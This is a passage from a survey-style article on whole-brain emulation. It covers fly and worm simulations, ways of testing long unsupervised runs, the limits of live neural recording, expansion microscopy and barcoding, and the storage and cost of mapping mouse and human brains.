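Including the nerve cord isn't enough to make a simulated fly walk. In Muñoz Arias's model, the leg circuits produced a rhythm with smooth firing-rate neurons but almost never with spiking ones, and the fly couldn't stand up or coordinate six legs. In Minnick and colleagues' model of the escape circuit, the giant fibre makes only 13 chemical synapses onto the motor neurons for the jump muscles, too few to activate them. The signal got through only after the researchers added a connection by hand to represent the missing electrical synapses.

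The body model can also cause errors. In free flight, Muñoz Arias's simulated fly tipped over within about a quarter of a second. The body model lost half its rotation in about half a wingbeat, while a real fly takes about two wingbeats. Even a perfectly simulated nervous system might steer such a body badly, because it would be adapted to different mechanics. A modeller who then adjusted the synapses until the fly stayed upright would be changing the brain to compensate for an error in the body.

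The gut and hormones form slower feedback loops between the brain and body. Sensors in the crop, the fly's food store, influence the throat's motor neurons and may limit feeding as the crop fills. A descending neuron, DNg27, connects both to the motor neurons that power the wings and to brain cells that release corazonin, a hormone that mobilises energy stores. A simulated fly without these organs could fly for hours without running out of energy.

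### Building the interface from measurements

The brain-and-cord map already identifies many of the cells that link the nervous system to the body, including about 800 motor neurons and 15,600 sensory neurons, and matches many of them to muscles or sense organs. Brunton and colleagues consider accurate matches the most critical requirement and say that completing them will take much more work.

The next step is to measure what each type of cell does. For a joint sensor, an experimenter would move the joint through a range of angles and speeds while recording the neuron. For a motor neuron, the experimenter would trigger spikes at different rates and measure the muscle's force at several lengths. Muscles also need testing while they shorten and stretch, since the same activation produces a different force in each case. Experimenters also have to measure each hormone's effect on each organ.

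Some of these values are hard to measure directly. Wang-Chen and Ramdya note that recording from muscles can interfere with natural movement, and that modellers often leave muscle strength as a free parameter. As a partial solution, they describe replaying a real animal's recorded movements in a body model and calculating the forces and sensory signals that must have accompanied them. This gives the total force at a joint more reliably than each muscle's share, because opposing muscles can both pull harder without changing the movement.

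A modeller who still uses a trained controller to model the nerve cord also needs data on how descending neurons affect movement. Eon Systems suggests recording more of these neurons to learn how their firing rates relate to specific behaviours.

If the modeller adjusts the interface between brain and body until the simulated fly walks, the walking is mostly a result of that fitting. To avoid this, the modeller can fit the muscles and sensors to separate experiments and fix them before connecting the brain, so that the interface isn't trained to produce walking.

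## Testing whether a simulation can be left to run

A simulated fly that walks and feeds correctly for ten seconds may still freeze, convulse or starve an hour later. Nobody will correct these faults during an unsupervised run, so the modeller has to find them in advance. This takes tests that a bad model can't pass by luck. The tests also shouldn't require the model to match one animal's activity spike for spike, because even a perfect model wouldn't do that.

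### How fast two copies drift apart

Take two copies of the same simulated brain that start with slightly different voltages. If the network is chaotic, the difference $\delta$ between them grows exponentially at first:

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial difference, $\lambda$ is the rate of divergence, and $T$ is the time until the difference reaches a chosen size $\Delta$. The table uses an illustrative $\lambda$ of 10 per second and a $\Delta$ of 5 mV, which is enough to add or remove a spike.

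| Initial difference | Time until the copies differ by 5 mV |
|---|---|
| 1 mV | 0.16 seconds |
| 0.001 mV | 0.85 seconds |
| 0.000001 mV | 1.5 seconds |
| 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ mV | 3.4 seconds |

Each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about 0.7 seconds. The error in the last row is roughly the rounding error for a voltage near −52 mV stored as a 64-bit number, which Linssen and Koene note is the default on modern computers. Two computers that round differently could therefore run the same program from the same start and produce different spikes within four seconds. A wrong weight affects the simulation more than a wrong starting voltage because it adds a new error at every step.

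In some networks, $\lambda$ is negative and differences between the two copies shrink. Strong sensory input can help by pushing both copies in the same direction. A modeller can measure $\lambda$ in a simulation by changing one voltage slightly and tracking how the difference grows or shrinks, but this gives the model's rate of divergence, which may differ from the animal's.

Forecasts of real brain activity also get worse the further ahead they reach. In *POCO*, Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) predicted recordings from zebrafish, mice and worms 16 steps ahead, and the error rose gradually over those steps. One model they tested was a transformer that predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as input for the next. When trained on single recordings, it did worse on four of five datasets than copying the last observed value. Reusing its own predictions probably isn't the only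 reason, since a model that predicts all 16 steps at once also did worse than copying on two datasets.

When a model runs on its own output, its activity must neither die out nor keep growing without limit. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports that this was achieved with a model given only the last four seconds of activity. Stable activity is a minimum requirement, because a network can maintain a reasonable level of activity without doing anything the fish would do.

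### Matching the statistics instead of the path

A simulation should be judged by whether the real animal could have produced the same run. To test this, a modeller can run the simulation many times from slightly different starting states and check whether a recording of the real animal would stand out among the runs. The comparison should cover behaviour as well as neural activity, including how often the fly walks, how long each walk lasts and what it usually does next. Each situation should be compared separately, because a model that eats the right amount on average may eat only when it is full. Recordings from several animals show how much variation is normal.

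The usual measures of accuracy can favour the wrong model. Suppose a neuron is active 30% of the time, at unpredictable moments. One model keeps the neuron silent forever. Another makes it active 30% of the time, but at its own random moments. Compared with the real neuron moment by moment, the silent model is wrong 30% of the time and the random model 42% of the time, so the silent model scores better even though only the random model has the right level of activity.

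| Model | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Right amount of activity, random timing | 0.42 | 0.21 |

Lower is better in both columns. The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and outcome, and by that measure the dead neuron wins. The CRPS, or continuous ranked probability score, judges the whole range of a model's predictions:

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average of } |X - y| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |X - X'|$$

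where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent runs of the model and $y$ is the real outcome. The second term gives credit for variation between runs, so the realistic neuron comes out ahead. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, suggest adding this score to their benchmark of zebrafish brain activity, along with measures of rhythm and of how activity at one moment relates to activity at the next.

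### Five tests and their controls

The table lists five tests from easiest to hardest. Each has a control that should fail, either a deliberately poor model or an altered run. If the control also passes, the test provides little evidence about the simulation.

| Test | Control |
|---|---|
| Predict activity in recordings that the modeller didn't use for fitting | Predict that nothing changes, or that each neuron repeats its average response to the stimulus |
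| Predict the effects of activating or silencing neurons for the first time | A scrambled connectome, fitted to the same data with the same effort |
| Behave like the animal in new situations | The same body and controllers with a scrambled or random network as the brain |
| Learn like the animal | Learning rates set to zero, and training in which the odour and the punishment never coincide |
| Remain stable for days | A silent network, and a recording played in a loop |

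A good scrambled connectome keeps each neuron's total input and output, which the shuffled version of the 2024 fly model did not. Behavioural tests can mislead when the controller has been trained, because training can make up for the wrong wiring. Even a worm connectome learned to walk in a fly's body.

A learning test should compare the simulation's whole course of learning with the animal's, including how fast the memory forms, how far it spreads to similar odours and when it fades. The test should also include unpaired training, in which the odour and the shock are presented at separate times, because either one can change behaviour by itself.

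A silent network is stable, in that it never has a seizure, but it is useless. The model must therefore still pass the other four tests at the end of a long run. A single run can also miss rare failures. A simulation with a 1% chance per hour of entering a state that it can't leave has a 79% chance of lasting a day but only an 18% chance of lasting a week, so one successful week is weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of month-long runs would succeed, a modeller needs 29 independent month-long runs without a failure, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. The runs can take place at the same time on different computers.

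### ZAPBench

ZAPBench applies the easiest of these tests to nearly a whole vertebrate brain. Lueckmann, Immer and their team held the head of a six-day-old zebrafish larva still and showed the animal moving patterns that responded to its attempts to swim. They presented nine kinds of visual stimulus over two hours while a microscope recorded calcium levels in 71,721 neurons about every 0.9 seconds.

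A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of this activity (about four seconds or four minutes) and must predict the next 32, or about half a minute. It may also use information about the stimulus. For eight of the stimuli, the researchers used 70% of the recording for training, 10% for choosing between versions of a model and 20% for the final test. They used the ninth only for testing. The score is the mean absolute error over all neurons.

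Most of the first models beat the simple controls on average. But only 53 of 120 results were better than repeating each neuron's average response to the stimulus when the models were given four seconds of activity and tested at the end of the half minute. A model that predicts the microscope's video directly did best with the short input, especially when predicting one step ahead. With four minutes of input, it was about level with three other types of model.

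One of those three predicts each neuron's activity from that neuron's past activity alone. A model can therefore do well on ZAPBench without any information about how neurons affect each other, but a bottom-up simulation has to get those effects right. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some of the fish's activity is random or depends on things the researchers didn't record, such as smells.

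Later work has made little difference. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, pretraining the video model on two other fish did not improve it. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite forecasting programs to improve their scores on tasks that included ZAPBench. The resulting software forecasts the recording better, but it does not simulate the fish.

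The more important entries will use the wiring of the same fish. Google Research's *Open datasets* reports that a draft of the connectome was finished in 2026. Janelia gives outside laboratories early access if they agree not to submit papers using the data before December 2027, so the first independent results may be more than a year away.

### A fish whose wiring is known exactly

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested how much knowing the wiring helps to predict neural activity, using a simulated fish in place of a real animal. The fish's circuit has 36 units that turn visual motion into swimming commands, and the researchers know every connection. They had a language model write and improve programs that predict the circuit's activity. They trained the programs on three patterns of motion and tested them on a fourth.

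When the programs could use any connections, the best one was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the familiar patterns, but its accuracy fell sharply on the new pattern. It had largely missed the circuit's real connections from early to late visual units and relied instead on nonexistent connections among the late units.

The researchers then gave the search a list of which connections exist, but not their strengths or signs. The best program now performed far better on the new pattern. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, and its error in the effect of one unit on another fell more than 30-fold. A high score on familiar data had not been enough to distinguish a nearly correct circuit from a wrong one.

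The study also shows how a test can reject a correct model. When run without sensory input, the circuit's true equations predicted its activity less accurately than assuming that each unit stays at its recent average. The equations were right that activity fades when input stops, but the input had continued during the recording. A test therefore has to include all the sensory input the animal received.

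A real brain would be much harder. The simulated recordings had almost no noise and included every unit, and the search used hints about the circuit's overall organisation as well as its connections. Even so, the researchers' advice to judge models of real brains mainly on unfamiliar stimuli or perturbations seems sound.

### Ratings and test batteries

No existing simulation has passed all five tests, and most have attempted only one or two. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* instead rates models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. The table shows the levels for four of these dimensions.

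| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of behaviour | None | Some familiar situations | All familiar situations | New situations |
| Learning horizon | None | Seconds | Days | Years |
| Plasticity | None | Limited, such as short-term changes | More extensive, such as spike timing | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several interacting modulators | A complex system with feedback |

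The other dimensions include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types and the detail of each neuron. No model scores highly on all ten, and some features don't appear in any model. On this scale, the 2024 fly model would get zero for plasticity and neuromodulation.

The ratings are useful for finding gaps, but many measure what a model contains rather than whether it is right. A simulated fly with the wrong learning rule in its mushroom body could get the same plasticity rating as one with the correct rule.

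Linssen and Koene propose a set of functional tests, mainly for human emulations. Some compare the network's activity with the original brain's: how much each group of neurons fires, how the intervals between spikes vary, which neurons are active together, and how the network responds to stimuli. These comparisons can also reveal faults in the software. If a simulation advances in time steps that are too large, neurons can start firing in unison, and the effect fades as the steps get smaller. Rerunning the same model with smaller steps or higher numerical precision is therefore a simple check.

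Other tests would use established psychological tasks. In an N-back task, for example, a person watches a sequence of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Linssen and Koene also suggest mazes, language tasks and questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original person's results, including poor ones, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia.

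They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or what score counts as a pass, and some tests may measure the same thing. They recommend checking that each test gives consistent results and predicts performance outside the test. For a fly or a fish, researchers would need equivalent tests of behaviours such as odour learning, escape, courtship and sleep.

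### The worm, still unfinished

*C. elegans* looks like the easiest animal to simulate. A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk traces the attempts back to a 1991 model of crawling. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University published a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head, but they had used machine learning to set the worm's electrical values to produce that reaction.

The best-known project, OpenWorm, began in 2011 as an open collaboration. It built tools that connect models of ion channels, neurons, muscles and a body moving through fluid, and its simulated worm can crawl. But signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the worm could not sense or react to the results of its own movements. Electrical recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, and the modellers had to estimate others from related channels in other species. According to the article in Asterisk,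 lack of data kept OpenWorm from progressing substantially towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain in its first decade.

Also in 2011, David Dalrymple planned a project called Nemaload that would use light to disturb living worms' neurons many thousands of times. Dalrymple wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave up the project in 2012, when methods for recording and controlling neurons were still immature.

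BAAIWorm, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2024, simulates a worm's brain, body and surroundings in a closed loop. Its brain has 136 neurons, each divided into small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, and its body has 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the model in detail.

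Much of the worm model's behaviour comes from fitting. Zhao and colleagues checked the electrical behaviour of five neurons against recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in real worms. Removing the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches disrupted crawling, which shows that the model depends on these parts but not that their values are correct. Fitting a scrambled worm connectome in the same way would be a better control. The model also omits more than half of the worm's neurons and has only one main behaviour.

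In 2024, a group led by Quilee Simeon trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling cells or bodies. The networks predicted neural activity reasonably well for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cut the error by about 36%. From this trend, the survey estimates that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take the same kind of recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many.

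The worm has been hard to simulate even with only 302 neurons, because a small network reduces the amount of computing but not the number of properties to measure in each kind of neuron. There are about 100 kinds, and researchers have made electrical recordings from few of them. By September 2025, when the survey appeared, no dataset covered 90% of the worm's neurons at once, partly because its soft body bends as it moves, which makes the neurons hard to follow. No simulation included neuropeptides, although they carry some of the worm's fast signals. Up to 40 or 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.

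Another reason is that the many laboratories studying the worm collect data under different conditions and for different purposes, and none has all the skills that a complete simulation needs. This makes the worm's history weak evidence that bottom-up simulation is impossible. It is stronger evidence that a connectome without the other measurements isn't enough, even for a very small animal.

### Can someone copy a brain without understanding it?

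The worm's history bears on a dispute over whether a modeller needs to know how a brain works as a whole. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson holds that it is enough to know how each type of component turns inputs into outputs and how the components connect. If every part responds correctly, he argues, the whole should too.

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this kind of testing would fail in practice. When a simulation behaves wrongly, it is hard to tell which of its many omissions is responsible. Without knowing what a circuit is for, researchers can't tell whether a missing receptor matters, or even whether the circuit is working. Byrnes points to the oxytocin neurons, whose bursts took decades to reproduce even though researchers knew exactly what they were looking for. Another example is delayed taste aversion, which short recordings would miss.

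Byrnes also doubts that studying components is less work than studying circuits. Brains contain many unusual components, such as a three-way synapse in the thalamus in which one neuron sends signals from its dendrites. Since the genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, Byrnes expects at most a few thousand distinct circuits. There might be just as many kinds of component.

A defender of Hanson's position can partly answer the problem of finding faults. In a small transparent animal, a modeller could feed each simulated neuron the recorded inputs of its real counterpart and compare the outputs. A mismatch would point to a particular neuron, whatever its function. But the test only works if the recording includes every input that matters. If a neuron responds to a peptide that nobody measured, the modeller will see a mismatch without knowing its cause.

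The neuroscientists Ed Boyden and Konrad Körding propose building a model, predicting the result of a new experiment, doing the experiment, correcting the model and repeating the process. Under a 2023 plan by Gal Haspel and colleagues, researchers would do similar work on the whole worm, systematically disturbing its neurons until they knew how each one responds. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says the plan assumes thousands of hours of experiments.

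The 2024 fly model suggests that this approach can work without a full theory of the brain. Researchers simulated the wiring, compared the predictions with real flies and traced one failure to what was probably a missing peptide. But they already knew that the circuit controlled feeding and which motor neuron to watch. That knowledge made the fault much easier to find, which supports Byrnes on the practical point. For circuits with no known purpose, the model will need many more perturbation experiments to make up for the lack of knowledge.

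A rival approach avoids the dispute by copying only behaviour, without measuring receptors or synapses. Researchers would film an animal, such as a mouse, in a laboratory full of sensors, then train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. This might produce convincing behaviour sooner, but the network's internal workings could be entirely different from those of the mouse's brain. Researchers couldn't expect it to predict what a drug does to a particular synapse, and its behaviour would be least reliable in situations missing from the training data.

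### What runs of different lengths need

The table rates the evidence that a simulation needs each kind of data for runs of three lengths. "Tested" means a simulation worked with the data in at least one case, or failed without it. "Measured" means animal experiments show that the process the data describe matters over that length of time. "Inferred" means the requirement is a reasonable guess. The last column applies only to longer-lived animals, since a worm lives about two weeks.

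| Data | Seconds | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Strong connections and their signs (tested) | Weaker connections and all electrical synapses (inferred) | Rules for the growth and loss of synapses (measured) |
| Synapses and neurons | One shared set of values, for simple reflexes (tested) | Values for each cell type, including short-term changes at synapses (inferred) | Processes that keep firing rates within limits (inferred) |
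| Neuromodulators | Starting levels and the fastest signals (measured) | Release, spread, removal and effects (measured) | Changes with growth, seasons and ageing (inferred) |
| Learning | None, for innate reflexes (tested) | Rules, rates and traces that last for hours (measured) | Consolidation, including gene activity (measured) |
| Body | Sensors and muscles (tested) | Digestion, energy stores and hormones (inferred) | Growth, ageing and repair (inferred) |
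| Recordings for checking the model | Responses to stimuli and to perturbed neurons (tested) | The same animal when hungry, fed, awake and asleep (inferred) | The same individual at intervals throughout its life (inferred) |

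## Whether the data can be collected at the needed resolution

A laboratory can map a dead brain slowly, using as many microscopes as it can afford. Responses and learning exist only in living tissue, where researchers have to record everything at once, within the animal's lifetime and without overheating the brain. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a living brain into parts and scan them in parallel. More money therefore speeds up mapping structure almost in proportion, but helps live recording much less.

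### Recording a living brain

By September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The table lists some of the largest recordings described in the report.

| Animal | Coverage | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 of 300 neurons | 1.7 |
| Zebrafish larva | Over 70,000 of about 100,000 neurons | About 1 |
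| Adult fly | Upper third of the brain | 8 to 12 |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million of 70 million neurons | 2 |

A spike lasts one or two milliseconds, so all these rates are far too slow to follow spikes directly. The recordings instead track the glow of calcium indicators, which outlasts the spike. With GCaMP7f, a common indicator, the glow fades by half in about 150 milliseconds. Only 1% remains after a second, so a microscope that returns to each cell once a second can miss a spike completely. A newer version fades by half in 40 milliseconds, which helps a fast microscope separate spikes but makes a slow one more likely to miss them.

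Faster recordings have lower spatial resolution. One team imaged the whole fly brain 28 times per second after surgically removing the air tubes that scatter light. The resolution in depth was about 10 micrometres, while most cell bodies in the fly's central brain are 2 to 6 micrometres wide, so neighbouring cells blur together.

Voltage indicators can show single spikes. In one zebrafish, researchers used them to image 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times per second. In mice, they have imaged about 300 neurons 400 times per second for just over 20 minutes. These indicators work only in the cell's thin membrane, so they give little light, and their brightness changes by 2 to 50% for a 100 mV change in voltage. The brightness of calcium indicators can change by more than 1,000%. Researchers compensate for the weak voltage signal with stronger light, which damages cells and usually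 limits a session to minutes.

Depth is a harder limit because brain tissue scatters light. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and excite the indicator only where two photons arrive almost together. They reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres into a mouse's cortex. Three-photon microscopes work more slowly and heat the tissue more, but they reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. Most of a mouse's brain is deeper than that.

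Even in a perfectly transparent brain, a scanning microscope would run out of time. If $b$ beams share $N$ neurons and visit each one $f$ times per second, the time per visit is

$$t = \frac{b}{Nf}$$

A single beam that scans a million neurons twice per second has 500 nanoseconds for each. If it scanned all 70 million neurons 200 times per second, it would have 0.07 nanoseconds for each, which is less time than the indicator takes to emit its light. Keeping 500 nanoseconds per neuron at that rate would take 7,000 beams. If each were as bright as the first, the brain would receive 7,000 times as much light, and the heat would kill it.

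Electrodes record spikes with excellent timing but take up space. A mouse recording with several probes captures hundreds to a few thousand neurons. One proposal is to scatter tiny wireless sensors through the brain and power them with ultrasound. The smallest proposed sensors are cubes about 50 micrometres wide. With one per neuron, they would fill 20 times the volume of the mouse's brain. Even if each sensor could record 100 neurons, the sensors needed would fill about a fifth of the brain's volume.

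The animal usually has to keep its head still as well. A microscope light enough for a mouse to carry records about 1,000 neurons. A zebrafish larva swims in bursts of up to 10 centimetres per second, which makes it hard to keep in view. Modellers therefore have the least data on behaviours such as hunting and fighting.

Recordings are also short. Across species, the longest cover at most about a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. A worm tolerates repeated sessions of 5 to 15 minutes, for a total of a few hours. In one fly experiment, researchers imaged for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week and collected more than 15 hours of recordings, but only from a small number of neurons.

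### Perturbing neurons and measuring chemicals

Perturbation experiments have the same depth limits and also need precise aim. In flies, genetic tools can often restrict a light-sensitive protein to a single cell type, and red light reaches it through the fly's outer shell. In zebrafish, experimenters mostly target whole regions because it is still difficult to reliably activate one chosen neuron. In mice, shaped two-photon beams can activate single cells, but only near the surface of the brain. In all three animals, the light that activates neurons can interfere with the light used for recording.

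The time needed for activation experiments depends on how many neurons the experimenter activates together. Randi and colleagues activated one worm neuron every 30 seconds. At that pace, activating each of the fly's 140,000 neurons once would take 49 days, and activating each of a mouse's 70 million would take 67 years. Activating every pair of fly neurons once would take more than 9,000 years. Experimenters could use the connectome to test only the pairs that share a synapse, about 0.01% of pairs in the fly, but they would miss pairs that communicate only through peptides.

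A neuromodulator sensor is usually a receptor with a fluorescent protein inserted, so that its brightness changes when the neuromodulator binds. One dopamine sensor responds in about 10 milliseconds and recovers in about 90, which is fast enough for most purposes. The main problem is the number of different chemicals. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts validated sensors for about 12 to 15 modulators. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, and chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides.

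Researchers can record two modulators at once with a green and a red sensor. If they had a sensor for each of the worm's 300 peptides, they would need 150 experiments to record every peptide once, and 44,850 to measure how every pair varies together.

### Why one animal matters

Taking wiring from one animal and responses from another adds the differences between the animals to the measurement errors. Suppose synapse size and strength have a correlation of 0.9 within an animal, and the sizes of matching synapses in two animals have a correlation of 0.5. In the simplest case, sizes from the first animal would predict strengths in the second with a correlation of only 0.45. Combining data from different animals can also separate values that work only as a set, such as the ion-channel conductances of a single lobster neuron.

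Very few datasets combine live recordings with a map of the same animal's wiring, and because mapping destroys the brain, nobody can add a missing recording later. Two that do are the mouse visual cortex sample, recorded in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days, and the ZAPBench zebrafish. Neither includes a map of receptors and ion channels. Boyden and Körding note that the existing worm data on wiring, gene activity and neural activity came from different animals and are too small for a model of the whole worm.

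Learning is even harder to capture in one animal. An electron microscope can image a synapse only once. To see how a memory changes synapses at ten points in time, researchers would need at least ten animals and would have to assume that all ten learned in the same way.

### Enlarging the tissue

Unlike electron microscopy, expansion microscopy can show many of a cell's molecules as well as its shape. Technicians form a gel throughout preserved tissue, attach the tissue's proteins to the gel, and loosen the structures that hold the tissue together. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart. An ordinary light microscope can then distinguish details that had been too close together.

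Light microscopes blur together details closer than about 250 nanometres sideways or 550 nanometres in depth. Expanding the tissue in a gel divides both limits by the expansion factor, so 16-fold expansion would ideally reduce them to 16 and 34 nanometres. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a method called LICONN that reached about 20 and 50 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough to trace neurons densely. Some newer gels expand tissue more than 40-fold.

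To find a particular protein, technicians add an antibody that binds to it and carries a fluorescent dye. They image the tissue, remove the antibodies and repeat with antibodies for other proteins. One team located more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain this way and aligned the images from different rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometres. The LICONN team labelled proteins on both sides of the synapse, including markers that distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. They also trained a neural network to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the number of staining rounds.

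Twenty proteins are a good start, but the worm has about 150 receptors for peptides alone. Labelling them all would take 38 rounds at four colours per round, and each round adds imaging time and data. Each protein also needs an antibody that works in expanded tissue. The worm's tough outer layer often keeps the labels out.

A label shows that a protein is present but not necessarily what it is doing. In the cerebellar gap junctions, for example, most of the channels seemed to be closed. A molecular map narrows the range of possible responses, but researchers still have to measure how the molecules behave in a living cell.

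### Barcodes for neurons

Molecular barcodes help match the pieces of broken fibres, which proofreaders now have to reconnect. Technicians make each neuron produce its own combination of marker proteins, then stain the tissue for all the markers. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is damaged.

PRISM, a method developed by the research organisation E11 Bio, uses viruses to deliver the genes for 18 marker proteins to neurons. The combination of proteins a neuron makes serves as its barcode. In about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, expanded fivefold, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour. The barcodes could also be used to match fragments of the same neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

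With $b$ markers, each present in half the neurons at random, there are $2^b$ barcodes. The chance that a neuron shares its barcode with at least one of its $k$ partners is roughly

$$P \approx \frac{k}{2^b}$$

If each neuron's barcode is a random combination of markers, a neuron with 4,000 partners has a 1.5% chance of sharing its barcode with at least one of them when there are 18 markers, and a 0.012% chance when there are 25. Knowing the neurons' positions would resolve many of the remaining clashes. Getting the markers into the cells is a greater obstacle, since one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Cells also produce the markers unevenly, so the far end of an axon may appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

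Barcoding has to begin while the animal is alive, so it could work for a laboratory mouse but not for a human brain preserved without it.

### A mouse brain and a human brain in numbers

The finished wiring map of a large brain would take up surprisingly little storage. For each synapse, the modeller has to store which neuron receives the signal, which takes 27 bits in a mouse and 37 in a human. Ten more bits can specify one of about 1,000 positions on that neuron. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in the rat hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which fit in 5 bits. Three constants describing short-term changes in the synapse's strength, at 5 bits each, add 15. For a mouse, images supply most of the data on the receiving neuron, position and size, but none of the constants for short-term changes.

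The table assumes voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 nanometres wide and 2 bytes per voxel. The mouse synapse count assumes the whole brain has the same synapse density as the visual cortex sample, and the human count is a round estimate, so both are uncertain.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Synapses | About 230 billion | About 150 trillion |
| Finished map | 1.6 terabytes | 1.3 petabytes |
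| Raw images, one colour | 1 exabyte | 2.4 zettabytes |
| Images compressed 128-fold | 8 petabytes | 19 exabytes |
| Time on one fast electron microscope | 79 years | 190,000 years |

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes, and a zettabyte is 1,000 exabytes. The raw human brain images would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Compression makes this manageable. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a method that shrinks electron-microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the later tracing of neurons.

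The microscope times assume a 91-beam machine that runs day and night and averages 200 million voxels per second. Twenty such machines could image a mouse brain in about four years. At LICONN's demonstrated speed, one light microscope would need about 370 years, but it is a standard instrument that costs far less. ExA-SPIM, another light microscope for expanded tissue, images 946 million voxels per second and costs about $175,000 to $250,000, but its resolution is too coarse to trace every neuron. If someone built an instrument with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, it would take about seven years per colour to image a mouse brain.

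Expanding tissue 16-fold in each direction also increases its volume about 4,000 times, so a mouse brain becomes about 2 litres of gel and a human brain about 5 cubic metres.

### What it would cost

Electron microscopes of this kind cost roughly $1,000 to $5,000 per hour to run, so the mouse's 79 microscope-years would cost between $0.7 billion and $3.5 billion. Proofreading used to be the largest expense. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a 2023 estimate that proofreading made up over 95% of the total cost, and would cost $1 billion or more for a mouse brain.

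Automation has sped up proofreading. Proofreading the nearby branches of one neuron in the mouse sample takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 per hour. In a newer sample from the mouse hippocampus, proofreading was about five times as efficient. PATHFINDER, a 2025 AI system, increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The table applies each rate to all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain.

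| Method | Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly manual | $400 | $28 billion |
| Five times as efficient | $80 | $5.6 billion |
| 84 times as efficient | About $5 | $0.3 billion |

These totals are rough. The 40-hour figure comes from an unusually difficult type of neuron, and most neurons in the mouse brain are small cells in the cerebellum. But the figure excludes distant branches, which could add a lot of work. If the 84-fold gain holds across a whole brain, imaging will cost more than proofreading.

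Recent projects give some reason for caution about that gain. Proofreading FlyWire took 33 person-years, and the 2026 plan for Janelia's zebrafish, which has about as many neurons, still involves 35 person-years. Automation has made larger brains feasible, but people still do much of the work.

The total cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects, and Zanichelli and colleagues project that it will reach about $1 by 2030. They use budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome, or about $14 per neuron, and $100 billion for a human one, or just over $1 per neuron. Imaging would have to become much cheaper to fit the human budget, since 190,000 microscope-years at $1,000 per hour would cost about $1.7 trillion.

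Measuring every synapse's response in living tissue would take too long. If a laboratory could measure ten synapses a day, it would need 63 million years to measure the 230 billion in a mouse brain. A thousand laboratories would still need 63,000 years, and the stimulation used to measure the synapses would change many of them. No plausible fall in cost would make this practical, so the builders of a mouse simulation will have to infer nearly all its synaptic responses from something easier to measure.

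### Learning the rules in small animals

One proposed solution is to learn how structure determines function in animals small enough to measure completely, then apply the result to larger ones. In symbols, researchers would look for a function

$$\text{response} = f(\text{shape},\ \text{molecules},\ \text{cell type})$$

Researchers would fit $f$ to neurons and synapses whose responses they had measured. For a mouse, they would measure only the terms on the right, all of which survive in preserved tissue. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends this strategy because recording every neuron in a mammal seems infeasible for the foreseeable future.

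The most detailed plan is for systematically disturbing the worm's neurons. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of producing a light-sensitive protein. A single flash would then activate about two neurons in a typical worm, with the set varying randomly from worm to worm, so the experimenters wouldn't have to aim the light at particular neurons.

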